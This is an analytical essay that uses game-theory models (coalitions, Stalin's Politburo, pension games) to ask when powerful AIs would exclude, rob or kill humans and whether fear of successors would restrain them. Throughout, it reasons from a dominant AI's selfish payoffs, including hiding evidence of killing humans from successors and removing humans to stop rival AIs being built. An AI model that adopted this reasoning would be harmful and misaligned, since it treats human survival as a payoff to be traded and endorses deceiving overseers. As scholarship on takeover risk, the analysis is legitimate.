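The option to quit and the first move probably worked by drawing attention to one player. A, as the strongest AI, would attract attention anyway, and it could announce that the rule protects only AIs. B and C might accept this because each expected the other to, even if C would have preferred the all-agents rule. But a boundary that the AIs accept because A chose it depends on A's position. Once D is the strongest, it may stand out instead and announce a different boundary.

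AIs would probably talk at length before they divided up the world. In 2014, Isoni and colleagues let players make offers and counter-offers on the board for 90 seconds. The players' first priority was to collect all the available money, and they rarely left discs unclaimed. Their second was to share the money as evenly as they could. They used closeness mainly to decide who got the larger share when the discs wouldn't divide evenly. Schelling expected focal points to keep their power when people could talk, but in this experiment closeness mattered less than either of the other two aims.

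The effect on humans would depend on who takes part in the talks. If A, B and C negotiate alone, the humans' property looks like unclaimed discs, and leaving it with them looks wasteful. If humans take part, moving a farm from a human to an AI adds nothing to the total and makes the shares less equal.

### What stands out to language models

The AIs might not notice the same things as people. Aharon and colleagues used 28 questions from an earlier experiment in which people in Amsterdam and Nottingham either picked an answer freely, guessed what a partner would pick, or tried to match a partner. They asked the models each question 90 times, with the answers in three random orders. On the Amsterdam questions, the models matched about as well as people. On the Nottingham questions, people did clearly better, because the models tended to pick options that were central in some way, while people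 also used other cues.

Two further results suggest that this depends more on attention than on intelligence. Asking the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their scores to the human level or above. Having them reason for longer didn't help and sometimes lowered their scores. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first option on the list, which is useless when the list is in random order. If more capable AIs behave the same way, A, B and C won't find the right boundary just by thinking harder.

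The models had less trouble with conflicts of interest. Aharon and colleagues also gave them a version of the board game in which each player assigned every disc to one side and both lost a fifth of a disc's value if they disagreed about it. GPT-oss-120B averaged 28.5 points against choices students had made earlier, and the students averaged 32.0. When the researchers told the model to be greedy, it averaged 27.3 and the students 31.5, so both did slightly worse. The model behaved much like a simple program that gives each disc to the nearest player.

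None of these games involved choosing whom a rule should protect. A more direct test would offer several different models the five boundaries and reward them for choosing the same one, first with equal payoffs and then with a bonus for "AIs only". Current models' training data includes many stories that set humans against machines, so the line between the two could stand out to them even if it has no special importance in how they work.

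A convention among AIs may not last. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) found that groups of language models can form conventions, and that a committed minority, which sticks to its own choice whatever the others do, can overturn them. The change such a minority brings about could help or harm humans.

### When leaving humans out pays more

A simple model shows the effect of a higher payoff. AIs meet in pairs, and both get nothing if they follow different rules. If both follow the all-agents rule, each gets 10. If both follow the AI-only rule, each gets 12, because they also get the humans' property. An AI should follow the all-agents rule only if it is more than 54.5% sure that the other will. If the AI-only rule gives each of them 16 instead, it has to be about 62% sure.

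The bonus also changes how much a committed minority can achieve. Suppose each AI remembers its last five partners and follows whichever rule would have paid it more against them. When the AI-only rule pays 12, an AI follows the all-agents rule if at least three of the five did. If 30% of AIs are committed to the all-agents rule and everyone else starts with the AI-only rule, about 16% of the uncommitted AIs will have met three or more committed ones. They switch, which makes others more likely to switch, until everybody follows the all-agents rule. When the AI-only rule pays 16, an AI switches only if at least four of its five partners followed the all-agents rule, and that rule's share stalls at about a third of the population. At the same payoff, if everyone else started with the all-agents rule, a 10% minority committed to the AI-only rule would convert them all, because two partners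 out of five would be enough to make an AI switch.

People seem to respond similarly to bonuses if everyone benefits. In games that Isoni and colleagues describe, players chose between a split of 7 and 6 and an equal split that paid both of them less than 6, and the overwhelming majority chose 7 and 6. When the equal split paid 6 each, so that the unequal split benefited one player and hurt neither, only 60% chose 7 and 6. Two players choosing at those rates would match only 52% of the time. An AI-only rule that enriched A alone would therefore be a less reliable focal point than one that gave every AI a share, so A would have good reason to give B and C some of the humans' property.

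Salience can decide between two rules with similar payoffs, and it can sometimes outweigh a small difference. But if the AI-only rule gave every AI a much larger payoff, AIs would tend to adopt it even if Critch is right that strangers would find the all-agents rule most natural.

This would change if C expected the AI-only rule to hurt it later. Suppose C gets 10 under the all-agents rule and is safe. Under the AI-only rule, it gets 12, or nothing if the stronger AIs turn on it. C should prefer the all-agents rule if excluding humans creates more than a one-in-six chance that they will. If C would get 16 instead of 12, the chance has to be above 37.5%.

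## When removing one party makes removing the next worthwhile

To estimate that chance, C has to judge whether the stronger AIs could turn on it once the humans were gone, and whether they would gain by doing so. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built a model for questions of this kind in papers from 2008 and 2009, with juntas and dictatorships in mind. Egorov and Sonin (2026) restate the model in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, alongside later work on how rulers keep power.

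The model has four rules:

1. Each player has a fixed amount of power, and everyone knows how much.
2. Any group with more than half of the total power can remove everyone else for good.
3. Those who remain can then do the same again, and no promise to refrain is binding.
4. When the removals stop, the remaining players divide a prize in proportion to their power.

### Why the weaker partner refuses

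Suppose three players, named for their powers of 3, 4 and 5, split a prize in proportion to power. Players 3 and 4 have a combined power of 7, so they could remove Player 5, which would raise Player 3's share from a quarter to three-sevenths. But Player 4 would then be stronger than Player 3 and could take everything. Player 3 foresees this and refuses to join. The weaker partner in any other pair would refuse for the same reason, so all three players stay.

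If a Player 10 joins, Players 3, 4 and 5 have 12 between them, which is enough to remove it. This time none of the three has a reason to refuse, since they would be safe together afterwards. Player 10 can't save itself by making a counter-offer to two of them, because they know it would outweigh any two of them combined.

With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the other three remove the weakest player instead. Players 4, 7 and 10 can form a safe trio, since any two of them outweigh the third. No trio that includes Player 2 is safe. In a trio with Players 4 and 7, for example, Player 7 would outweigh the other two and rule alone.

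A *self-enforcing coalition* is a group that no subgroup is both able and willing to break up by removing the rest. The central result is that a group is self-enforcing when every subgroup strong enough to take over would itself fall apart. A single player can't fall apart, so one can start there and work upwards, checking pairs, then trios and so on. If several self-enforcing subgroups could take over, the one with the least total power does so, because its members get the largest shares. (Any two majorities have at least one member in common, and that member will prefer the one that pays more.)

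| Powers | Who goes | Who stays |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | Nobody | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 10 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 2 | 4, 7, 10 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 | Nobody | 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 |

So one removal needn't lead to another. Players 3, 4 and 5 can remove Player 10 and then live together indefinitely, even though each has just seen the others remove someone. They trust one another only because none of them could profit from a further removal.

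### Small differences and short sight

If all the players have nearly the same power, a group is stable when its size is one less than a power of two, such as 1, 3, 7 or 15. A pair is unstable because the slightly stronger member can remove the other. A trio is stable because any two who removed the third would be left as an unstable pair. A group of four is unstable because three members can remove the fourth and form a stable trio. Groups of five and six are unstable for the same reason. Seven is stable because any majority would have four, five or six members, and groups of those sizes are unstable.

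But if the players have exactly the same power, the stable group sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Two equal players hold each other in check, so they can safely remove a third. A trio of equally powerful AIs would therefore be unsafe, though a slight difference in their powers would make it safe. Real AIs could hardly measure one another's power so precisely, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact numbers in these examples.

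The players also have to think ahead. Short-sighted players would join any plot that immediately raised their share, and one is nearly always available, because everyone except the weakest player can gain by removing the weakest. They would keep removing players until one ruled alone, unless the last two were exactly equal and neither could remove the other. The group would unravel this way even if no removal set a precedent.

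People seem to fall somewhere in between. In *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions*, Jandoc and Juarez (2019) had people play the game for money with powers of 20, 35 and 45. As with 3, 4 and 5, far-sighted players should all stay together, because the weaker partner in any pair would be removed next. But for almost the whole experiment, all three stayed together in less than half of the games. That share rose as people gained experience, and rose slightly when the researchers raised the prize from $5 to $20 or $50.

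Players with 35 or 45 tended to propose a pact to the player with 20, and about half of the players with 20 accepted. Accepting could make sense, because the weakest player gets 20% of the prize if everyone stays but 36% in a pact with the player who has 35. Joining that pact is better than a certain 20% if the partner is more than 55% likely to keep it. Jandoc and Juarez suggest that some stronger players might keep such pacts out of fairness, or in the hope of similar treatment when they drew a low number.

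If AIs were like these players, a trio that ought to be stable would often break up, whether or not it had excluded humans. More experience or foresight would make the trio safer, but for the same reason it would make an AI-only rule more durable.

### Stalin's Politburo

Acemoglu and colleagues use the last row of the table to describe the struggle to succeed Stalin. They assign Stalin a power of 20, the security chief Lavrentiy Beria 10, and Nikolai Bulganin, Georgy Malenkov and Nikita Khrushchev 5, 4 and 3.

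While Stalin was alive, the other four had a combined strength of 22 and could have removed him. But Beria would then have faced the three weaker men, who had 12 to his 10, so he had reason not to help. Stalin couldn't act without at least one ally, and the loss of any of the four would have left him stronger than the rest put together, so no ally should have agreed to help him. When Stalin died in March 1953, the balance that had protected Beria disappeared. The others arrested him in June and had him shot in December.

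The story fits well, but Acemoglu and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate it, and nobody had measured these men's power beforehand. Later events fit less well. The three survivors should have been stable together, but Malenkov lost the premiership in 1955, and by 1958 Khrushchev, the weakest of the three in the model, had pushed the other two aside. He ran the party organisation and used it to promote his supporters, so his power didn't stay at 3.

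Broader evidence supports the more modest claim that no ruler is safe from his own associates. Egorov and Sonin cite an estimate by the political scientist Milan Svolik that coups deposed 205 of the 303 authoritarian rulers in power between 1945 and 2002. They also cite Newson and Trebbi's finding that rival factions in China and sub-Saharan Africa often share power for long periods rather than fighting until one holds all the power.

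Francois, Rainer and Trebbi found that ruling coalitions in African governments are fairly large and represent ethnic groups roughly in proportion to their size. Egorov and Sonin think this fits the model well. The large coalitions do fit, but the model gives no general reason to include a small group in proportion to its size. In the model, the other members would often drop the group and divide its share, so something else probably protects these groups, such as the trouble they could cause if excluded.

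### Humans beside three AIs

This example applies Acemoglu and colleagues' rule to AI, which they didn't write about, and uses invented numbers. A, B and C from the opening example now have powers of 5, 4 and 3, so A can no longer act alone. The humans count as a single party with a power of *h*, which is generous to them because they would probably find it harder than the AIs to act together.

Suppose *h* is 0.5. C and B might consider siding with the humans against A. But once A had gone, B would have 4 and C and the humans together only 3.5, so B would rule alone, and C should therefore refuse. Any other group of two AIs and the humans fails in the same way, because the stronger AI would outweigh its two partners. But a group of all three AIs is stable. They remove the humans, each gets about 4% more than before, and no further removal follows.

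Now suppose *h* is 2. If B, C and the humans remove A, C and the humans have 5 between them, enough to restrain B, so the trio is stable. C gets a third of the prize, compared with a quarter if the three AIs had removed the humans instead, and B's share is also larger. B and C therefore join the humans in removing A, the strongest AI.

| Humans' power | Who goes | Who stays |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Humans | A, B, C |
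| 1 to 5 | A | B, C, humans |
| 5 to 12 | Humans | A, B, C |
| Above 12 | A, B, C | Humans |

If the humans' power is between 5 and 12, they are the strongest single party and suffer the same fate as Player 10. If their power declined steadily relative to that of the AIs, they would be in danger first when the AIs' combined power exceeded theirs, and again when the humans became too weak to matter.

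The cut-off at 1 comes from the gap between neighbouring AIs, not from any minimum power that deserves respect. If the AIs had powers of 3, 4.9 and 5, humans with a power of only 0.2 could decide a conflict between the two strongest. Those two would keep the humans as a counterweight and remove C, which is fifteen times as powerful as the humans. Humans would therefore be safest among closely matched AIs, although nobody could rely on the AIs staying closely matched.

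At 0.5, fear of being next gives C no reason to protect the humans. If the others remove the humans, C can tell that it won't be next, because A can't remove C without B's help, and B would be next if it helped. The AI-only rule is stable for the same reason that Players 3, 4 and 5 were stable after removing Player 10. Fear of being next protects a party only if that party's weight affects whether another can be removed. Assadi's argument therefore protects powerless humans only if removing them would affect C's prospects in some other way.

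### Where the weakest party is indispensable

The group with powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 illustrates such a change. Suppose the humans have the 3 and four AIs have the other numbers. Together, the humans and the three weaker AIs have 22, just enough to restrain the AI with 20. Without the humans, those three AIs would have 19, and the strongest would rule alone. The same would happen if the AI with 4, 5 or 10 disappeared. Each of the weaker AIs therefore has a reason to defend the humans as it would defend itself, even if it cares nothing about them and doesn't believe in precedents.

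Humans could also be worth keeping if nobody knows who will grow. Suppose A, B and C again have powers of 5, 4 and 3, and the humans have 0.5. B, C and the humans will stay as they are, but A will grow to some level between 5 and 10, with every level equally likely. Without the humans, A can rule alone at any level above 7, which has a 60% chance. With them, A has to reach 7.5, and the chance falls to 50%. Between 7 and 7.5, all four survive, because the humans' 0.5 is enough to stop A. Removing the humans would give B and C about 4% more but lower their chance of survival from 50% to 40%, so they should leave the humans alone.

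This insurance is worth less as the humans get weaker. With a power of 0.05, they would raise B's and C's chance of survival only from 40% to 41%. In the model they would also own very little, so there would still be no point in robbing them. But actual ownership needn't match power, and by this reasoning humans are in the worst position when they own a lot and have little power. If these humans owned a tenth of everything, taking it would increase the AIs' wealth by 11%, and a chance of survival one percentage point higher wouldn't be enough to stop them.

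### Refusing the first change

In these examples, C decides whether to join a plot by working out where it would lead. In a 2012 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues generalised the idea to changes in who holds power, including changes that most of those involved would like. Egorov and Sonin give a simple example with a ruler and a middle class. If the ruler gives the middle class some power, its property will be safer, so it will invest more and the ruler will collect more in taxes. Both would be better off. But the middle class could then use its new power to introduce full democracy, which would leave the ruler worse off than if nothing had changed.

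Suppose the ruler gets 4 a year now, would get 6 a year after the limited reform, and would get 1 a year under full democracy. If democracy follows a year after the reform, the ruler gets 6 once and 1 every year after that. This is better than 4 a year only for a ruler who values next year's income at less than 40% of this year's. A more patient ruler will refuse the reform, even though both sides would prefer it to the current arrangement if it lasted.

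C could refuse to exclude humans for the same reason. In the earlier example, C gets 10 under the all-agents rule and 12 under the AI-only rule. If these are yearly amounts, C discounts the future at 5% a year, and C is certain to lose everything at some point after the humans do, it should refuse unless its own exclusion is at least 35 years away. The more patient C is, the more reason it has to protect the humans, provided that it expects to be excluded after them.

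The ruler's fear is reasonable because the reform gives the middle class the power to go further. Excluding humans would similarly have to give A the power to go further. It does when humans have 3 units of power and the AIs have 4, 5, 10 and 20, but not when humans have 0.5 and the AIs have 3, 4 and 5.

Fear of further change also protects whatever arrangement exists. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues similarly argue that a ruler's supporters stay loyal because they can't be sure a challenger would include them in the next ruling group. The caution that could keep humans included at the start could therefore work against them once AIs had excluded them. C might oppose readmitting humans because that would reopen the question of whom the rule covers.

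A good reason to refuse also doesn't guarantee that everybody will. The political scientist Daniel Treisman examined every transition to democracy since 1800 and, according to Egorov and Sonin, found that more than two-thirds came about by mistake. For example, rulers called elections they expected to win, or started wars and lost them. An AI could similarly misjudge where an exclusion would lead, and the humans would be no better off than if it had foreseen the result.

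### Production and the division of the spoils

The model leaves out production, so the prize stays the same size however many players disappear, whereas Assadi's argument is largely about the prize shrinking as frightened AIs work and invest less. A rough calculation can account for this. When the humans have 0.5 out of 12.5, they get 4% of the prize, so the AIs lose by removing them if that reduces output by more than 4%.

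Guimaraes and Sheedy (2017), in *Guarding the guardians*, study rulers who want to promise to respect people's rights but have nobody above them to enforce the promise. They can make the promise credible only by sharing power more widely than they would later like. More people then benefit from the existing arrangement and will defend it against rebellions. A dominant AI that wanted others to invest might have to share power for the same reason. But it would matter greatly whether humans received a share, since AIs that shared power only with one another would have good reason to defend an arrangement without humans.

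The economist Roger Myerson comes to a related conclusion about a leader whose lieutenants can't trust him to reward them later. They support him only if he accepts limits on his authority, and withdraw their support if he breaks those limits. B and C could hold A to a rule in this way. They would presumably ask for limits on how A treated them, and would have to be persuaded to extend those limits to the humans.

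Another simplification is that the players' relative power never changes. In Egorov and Sonin's version, the survivors inherit a removed player's power in proportion to their own, so among players with power 5, 4 and 3, none ever outweighs the other two. But property may be worth far more to an AI than to owners who can't defend it. Suppose AIs A, B and C have power 5, 4 and 3, and the humans' factories would add 3 to their total. If they divide the factories in proportion to their power, they end up with 6.25, 5 and 3.75, and no AI can rule alone. If A keeps all the factories, it has 8 against the others' combined 7 and can remove them whenever it likes.

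B and C would then have a strong reason to resist A's seizure of human property, whatever it revealed about A's character. But they could deal with the danger by demanding their share, which wouldn't help the humans. Jandoc's 2016 dissertation, *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, studies what happens when winners gain power from what they take. In some cases, the players' choices no longer lead to a self-enforcing group without limits on which powers or coalitions are possible. So the result that the AIs stay together after removing the humans may not hold if the removal makes some of them stronger than others.

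### Making a record matter

The coalition model leaves out reputation, the omission that matters most for the precedent argument. Players respond only to how much power each one has now, not to how anyone has behaved in the past. Even if A removed humans cruelly, C would not regard A any differently for it. The model therefore shows only that C has nothing to fear if precedents don't matter, not that precedents are harmless.

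A record of past killings does matter in another model by Egorov and Sonin, which they call the killing game. A ruler faces a challenger, and chance decides who wins. The winner then chooses to execute or spare the loser. Executing the loser guarantees the winner a period without a challenger. A spared loser challenges again and may win.

In one equilibrium, everybody spares everybody, and the first two rivals take turns in power forever. In another, winners execute losers, or at least losers who have ordered enough executions themselves. Suppose X executed her predecessor and Y later defeats her. If Y spares X, X may return to power and decide Y's fate, and her record suggests that she would have Y killed. So Y has more reason to execute X than if X had spared her predecessor. X can foresee this, but having killed once, she has less to lose from a second execution than she had from the first,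 so she becomes more likely to kill again.

In this chain, one killing makes the next more likely, even if nobody's strength changes. The precedent argument so far lacks such a mechanism. If A killed the humans and later lost a struggle with B, B might destroy A rather than risk A's return, so A might spare the humans to avoid being destroyed.

However, the rulers in the killing game execute rivals who might come back for them. Egorov and Sonin argue that executions are more common where a defeated rival can't credibly promise to stop fighting. For example, the heir to a throne keeps his claim whatever he promises, while a deposed general can retire. Powerless humans aren't rivals, so killing them would be little evidence of what A does with a defeated AI.

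Past executions matter in this model because the players' strategies take them into account, and each player's strategy makes sense given the others'. They aren't evidence of a cruel character, since everyone knows everyone else's payoffs from the start. Egorov and Sonin warn that once strategies can depend on the whole history of a game, patient players can sustain almost any outcome. AIs could count the killing of humans against A, or they could count only the killing of AIs. Either way, each would have reason to do so because the others did.

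## Whether successors would treat an AI as it treated humans

The rulers in the killing game have rivals to fear, but a dominant AI might have none, and then nobody could punish it for what it did to humans. Assadi concedes that property rights would do little to protect humans in that case.

He thinks this case is unlikely because of how AI software improves. If each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, AIs that do the research could improve themselves faster and faster. Assadi thinks it's about 50% likely that AI research has recently met this condition, but the supply of chips and training data was growing at the same time. In a sudden burst of self-improvement, AIs would have only existing chips and data they produced themselves, which would probably slow them down.

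Yudkowsky and Soares find it hard to say whether one AI will come to dominate. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they suggest that a breakthrough might let one AI suppress its competitors, or that several AIs might merge. They count any amount of machinery as a single AI if it doesn't seriously compete with itself as it grows, so a million copies working toward the same end would be one AI.

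But a dominant AI might not stay dominant. Suppose A has nothing to fear from B, C or the humans, but thinks that a future AI, D, may be stronger than A and outside its control. D would then decide what happens to A, much as A now decides what happens to the humans. A can't make a deal with D, because D doesn't exist yet. It can only consider whether D would treat it better for having spared the humans.

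### Why the young might support the old

Economists have studied a similar problem since 1958, when Paul Samuelson described people who work when they are young and can't store food for their old age. Suppose a unit of food is worth 1 to a young worker and 3 to an old person who has none. If every generation feeds the one before it, each worker gives up 1 and later gets 3. But the old have nothing to offer in return, and the people who will feed today's workers haven't been born.

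Samuelson's solution was money. The old buy food with pieces of paper, and the young accept the paper because they expect to buy food with it later. The blog Moneyness (2012) objects that Samuelson never addresses how much coordination between generations this takes.

Peter Hammond's *Charity* (1975) showed that the young might support the old even without money. Rangel's *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods* (2003) sets out a simple strategy for games like Hammond's: feed the old unless they refused to feed somebody who deserved it. A worker who refuses without good reason saves 1 now and loses 3 later. The next generation is willing to punish that worker because withholding the food saves it 1. Since it refused only an offender, it still deserves support in its own old age, so the punishment lasts for one generation.

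The same reasoning could lead D to spare A, even if D neither cared about A nor feared it. D would only need to expect that a later AI, E, would treat D according to how D had treated A.

Generations may also overlap, as they do in a company. Cremer (1986) argued in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* that people with limited careers will cooperate more in an organisation that outlasts them. Suppose a firm has three workers, one in each year of a three-year career. A year's hard work takes effort worth 2 and gives all three workers a benefit of 1 each, so nobody would work hard just for their own share. If the two newer workers always work hard, and everyone stops for good if either of them shirks, each worker receives benefits worth 6 over a career for effort worth 4. A second-year worker who shirks gains 1 that year and loses 2 the next. The third-year worker has no future at the firm,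 so nothing can motivate them to work hard. This helps explain Cremer's finding that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest jobs.

An AI that was sure its successor would destroy it would, like the third-year worker, have no reason to hold back. It would have more reason to hold back if power changed hands slowly. *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) showed that almost any mutually beneficial outcome can last if the players live and overlap for long enough.

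### Paying for something that nobody will repay

Humans don't fit the pension game well, because they will probably never get to decide what happens to A. Sparing them is more like protecting a forest for people who haven't been born, because those who protect it won't benefit from it or get anything back from the people who do.

Rangel shows that selfish generations won't protect the forest for its own sake, but might if their pensions depend on it. In the example above, each generation gains 2 from the exchange of food. If the young feed only those who also protected the forest, each generation will give up as much as 2 to protect it, however much good the forest does. A forest that takes 2.5 to protect can't survive this way even if it is worth 100. If protecting it takes only 1.5, it can survive even if it is barely worth that to later generations. Similarly, whether selfish AIs spared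 humans would depend on how much the AIs had to give up to do so, not on how many humans there were or how much they had to lose.

Rangel also describes a model by Laurence Kotlikoff and colleagues that is closer to robbery. Each generation's government is tempted to tax savings heavily once people have saved. In the model, the next generation pays the old a large sum only if the old kept these taxes low. People can therefore lose their pensions for taking too much from savers, even though those who withhold them weren't the victims.

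But this works only if pensions are uncertain. If the law guarantees everyone a full pension, a generation that cuts down the forest still receives one. Rangel finds that compulsory pensions can reduce what people will voluntarily do for future generations. Likewise, if A could build an unbreakable rule into its successors never to harm older AIs, it would no longer need to spare humans, so humans would be safer if older AIs had to earn their protection.

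### Rules for former AIs and for all predecessors

Suppose that sparing the previous AI costs each dominant AI 1, that sparing the humans costs another 0.5, and that each AI later gains 3 if its successor spares it. At least three rules could last:

| Rule | Each AI pays | Each AI gains | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect all predecessors, humans included | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Protect former AIs only | 1 | 3 | 2 |
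| Protect nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the other AIs protect all predecessors and punish any AI that doesn't, an AI that robs the humans saves 0.5 and loses 3. If the others protect only former AIs, an AI that spares the humans loses 0.5 and gains nothing. If nobody protects anybody, an AI that spares its predecessor loses 1 and gains nothing. Games between generations often have many equilibria like this, and Rangel says that game theory can't yet predict which one people will expect.

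The AIs do best if they protect only former AIs, and they would probably choose that rule if they could all meet. But A has to act before its successors exist, and it can only guess which rule they will follow.

If A is the first dominant AI, the humans are the only predecessors it has had in its power, so D might judge A by how it treated them. But when workers fund retirees' pensions, the first retirees receive theirs without having paid for anyone else's. Similarly, a rule that protects only former AIs would protect A even though A never had an earlier AI to protect. D could then spare A regardless of what had happened to the humans.

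### A condition for sparing humans

Let 1 stand for everything A would have if it took the humans' property and nobody ever overtook it. Then A has a selfish reason to spare humans if

*s* × Δ × *V* > *c*

where:

- *s* is the chance that A will one day be at a successor's mercy
- Δ (delta) is the increase in A's chance of survival because it spared the humans
- *V* is the value to A of being spared
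- *c* is what A gives up by sparing the humans

For example, suppose *s* is 0.2, *V* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.01. If sparing the humans made A certain to survive when it would otherwise certainly have died, doing so would be worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to A, which is ten times *c*. A should therefore spare the humans if Δ is greater than 0.1, meaning that sparing them raises its chance of survival under a stronger successor by more than ten percentage points.

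These numbers are only illustrations, and the answer changes a great deal with them:

| Assumption | Δ has to be above |
|---|---|
| The original numbers | 0.1 |
| Sparing humans costs 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Sparing humans costs 0.05 | 0.5 |
| The chance of facing a stronger successor is 5% | 0.4 |
| The chance of facing a stronger successor is 2% | 1, which is impossible |

*V* also depends on when D takes over. If that is a century away and A discounts the future by 1% a year, *V* falls from 0.5 to about 0.18, and Δ has to be above 0.27.

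A could rob only the humans and treat every other AI well, so its gain from sparing humans is whatever it gets beyond what it would get under an AI-only rule. Comparing an AI that spares everyone with one that robs everyone leaves out this option and can overestimate Δ.

D might decide A's fate in one of four ways:

| How D decides | Chance | If A spared humans and AIs | If A spared only AIs | If A spared nobody |
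|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spares those who spared humans and AIs | 5% | Spares A | Destroys A | Destroys A |
| Spares those who spared other AIs | 50% | Spares A | Spares A | Destroys A |
| Spares everyone | 10% | Spares A | Spares A | Spares A |
| Spares no one | 35% | Destroys A | Destroys A | Destroys A |

With these invented chances, A survives 65% of the time if it spares everyone, 60% if it spares only AIs, and 10% if it spares nobody. A gets most of the benefit of mercy by sparing only AIs, so Δ, the gain in survival from also sparing the humans, is only 0.05. That gain is worth 0.005 to A, which is less than the 0.01 it gives up by sparing them.

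Only the first row contributes to Δ. A kind successor that forgives everything gives A no reason to spare humans, and neither does a ruthless one. The condition is therefore that A thinks there's more than a 10% chance that its successor will hold the treatment of humans against it.

### Successors who can't see far back

The threat that D will punish A for robbing the humans works only if D knows about the robbery and E knows why D punished A. If E can see only that D destroyed A, E can't tell whether D attacked a harmless predecessor or punished a robber. If E punishes D in both cases, D is better off sparing A whatever A did, and A can rob the humans safely. If E punishes D in neither case, D has no reason to spare A.

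In *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, Bhaskar (1998) found that even mild limits on what people know about the past can prevent the young from supporting the old in Samuelson's setting, if nobody chooses at random. According to Rangel, support fails in this way whenever each generation can see only a fixed number of its predecessors' actions, however large that number is.

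Even a long memory isn't enough to sustain support. Suppose each AI can see what the last three did. Its successor can't see the oldest of those actions, so it can't reward the AI for responding to that action correctly. The AI may as well ignore the oldest action and look at only the other two. Every AI will do this, and the same reasoning then reduces the two to one and then to none. If no AI responds to the past, none has a reason to support anyone.

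Support can survive with little information if people choose at random between giving and refusing. But people will randomise only if they are exactly indifferent between the two, and Bhaskar showed that slight random differences in their preferences destroy the arrangement. *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability* (Yoon, 2001) also found that cooperation fails in some games if newcomers see only recent history.

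AIs could keep much better records than people do, but A, as the dominant AI, would control the records that D reads. A could hardly hide the disappearance of eight billion people from an AI trained on their writing, but it could claim that they had attacked first or destroyed themselves. If D believed this, it would see no robbery to punish. If D only suspected that A was lying, Δ would be smaller than if D knew.

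### An AI that chooses its successors

The argument so far assumes that A has no control over D, but A might build D itself and give D the same goals as A. D would then be part of A by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, and A would have no more reason to fear D than to fear an upgrade. Greenblatt expected the cycle of generations to end this way. The better A can control its successors, the lower *s* is, and the less reason A has to spare humans.

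One reply is that goals drift. On AXRP, Assadi said he expects the first AIs to be fairly easy to align with human wishes, but later ones to move away from those wishes. People and companies will copy some kinds of AI more than others, and an AI's values aren't stored separately from the rest of its mind, so they can change when the rest does. A's successors might drift away from A's goals for the same reasons.

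Even small risks add up over many upgrades. If each upgrade has a 99% chance of preserving A's goals, the chance that they survive 100 upgrades is about 37%. With the numbers above, A can disregard its successors' opinion of it only if *s* is at most 2%. If any failure would leave A at its successor's mercy, keeping *s* that low through 100 upgrades requires a chance of failure of no more than about 1 in 5,000 per upgrade.

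A would also have trouble checking its work, because D would presumably be more capable than A. As with mutual inspection among rival AIs, a test that caught most bad designs might miss the ones that mattered.

However, a dominant AI, unlike companies in a race, can take as long as it likes. It can test D for a century, keep D weaker than itself, or decide not to build D. In the argument about drift, Assadi assumes an economy in which many parties make and copy AIs, but a single AI that controlled every data centre could stop most of that. So when A has least to fear from others today, it also has the best chance of never facing a successor it doesn't control.

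Fear of successors could even make A more dangerous to humans, because humans might build D. Daniel Filan told Assadi that an early AI's main reason to kill people would probably be that they might build other AIs with different goals, or stop it from doing what it wanted. Suppose leaving humans free raises the chance that A loses its position from 20% to 22%. Losing its position takes at least 0.5 from A, even if its successor spares it. The extra risk is therefore an expected loss of at least 0.01, as much as A gives up by leaving humans their property, and the threshold Δ has to exceed rises from 0.1 to at least 0.2.

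A could deal with this risk without killing or robbing anyone, by forbidding humans to build advanced AI and leaving them everything else. But enforcing the ban would take resources, and A might consider it safer to kill the humans.

### The last AI

Successors would also stop mattering if AI progress ended. Suppose everyone knows that G will be the last dominant AI. G has no successor to fear, so it has no selfish reason to spare F. F can foresee that nothing it does will persuade G to spare it, so F has no reason to spare E. The same reasoning applies to each earlier AI, back to A, which has no reason to spare the humans.

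Samuelson's solution has the same weakness. If young workers know that nobody will come after them, they won't accept paper money for their food, so the generation before them won't accept it either. Karl Shell, in *Overlapping Generations*, attributes the inefficiency Samuelson found entirely to the absence of a final date. If there is a last generation, somebody has to pay for a pension without getting one.

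The argument that starts from G requires everyone to know that G will be last. In the pension game, paying costs 1 and receiving support is worth 3, so a worker should pay if the chance of getting support is more than one in three. An AI that doesn't know whether progress has ended can make the same calculation. Even if the last AI recognises that it is the last and robs everybody, the earlier ones still have reason not to if they think it sufficiently likely that their own successor won't be the last.

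Filan suggested that this uncertainty might eventually end, once AIs reach the best possible performance per atom. Assadi thought this was far off, and that changes in society could make AIs obsolete even afterwards. Better ways to manage companies have made economies more productive, and fashions can change without improving anything. He recalled a craze among twelve-year-olds for animal-shaped rubber bands. The AIs that are best at making one toy may not be the best at making the next, so an AI could lose its job even if it had nothing left to learn about engineering.

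This reply works better for an ordinary AI worker than for a dominant AI. Losing a job to a change in fashion doesn't put A at anyone's mercy if it still controls the weapons and power stations. A needs to fear an AI that can overpower it, and changing tastes won't produce one if military technology has reached its limit.

A also can't be sure that it has reached the limit, because a method may look perfect only until someone thinks of a better one. So *s* stays above zero, but perhaps not by much. If *s* is 2% or less, A's fear of its successors can't protect humans even when Δ is 1.

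### Letting protection begin with oneself

D might also ignore the past. It could destroy A, take what A owned, and announce that from now on every AI must spare its predecessor. E may like this rule because it would protect E from its own successor. But E could destroy D and then make the same announcement. If every AI expects to be able to restart the rule this way, none has a reason to be the first to spare its predecessor.

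Bassetto, Huo and Ríos-Rull (2018), in *Organizational Equilibrium with Capital*, look for arrangements that can survive when decision-makers are free to ignore history. They require that nobody would rather restart the arrangement, and that the first person to act can't do better by waiting for the next person to start it. In the economic problems they study, good conduct builds up gradually.

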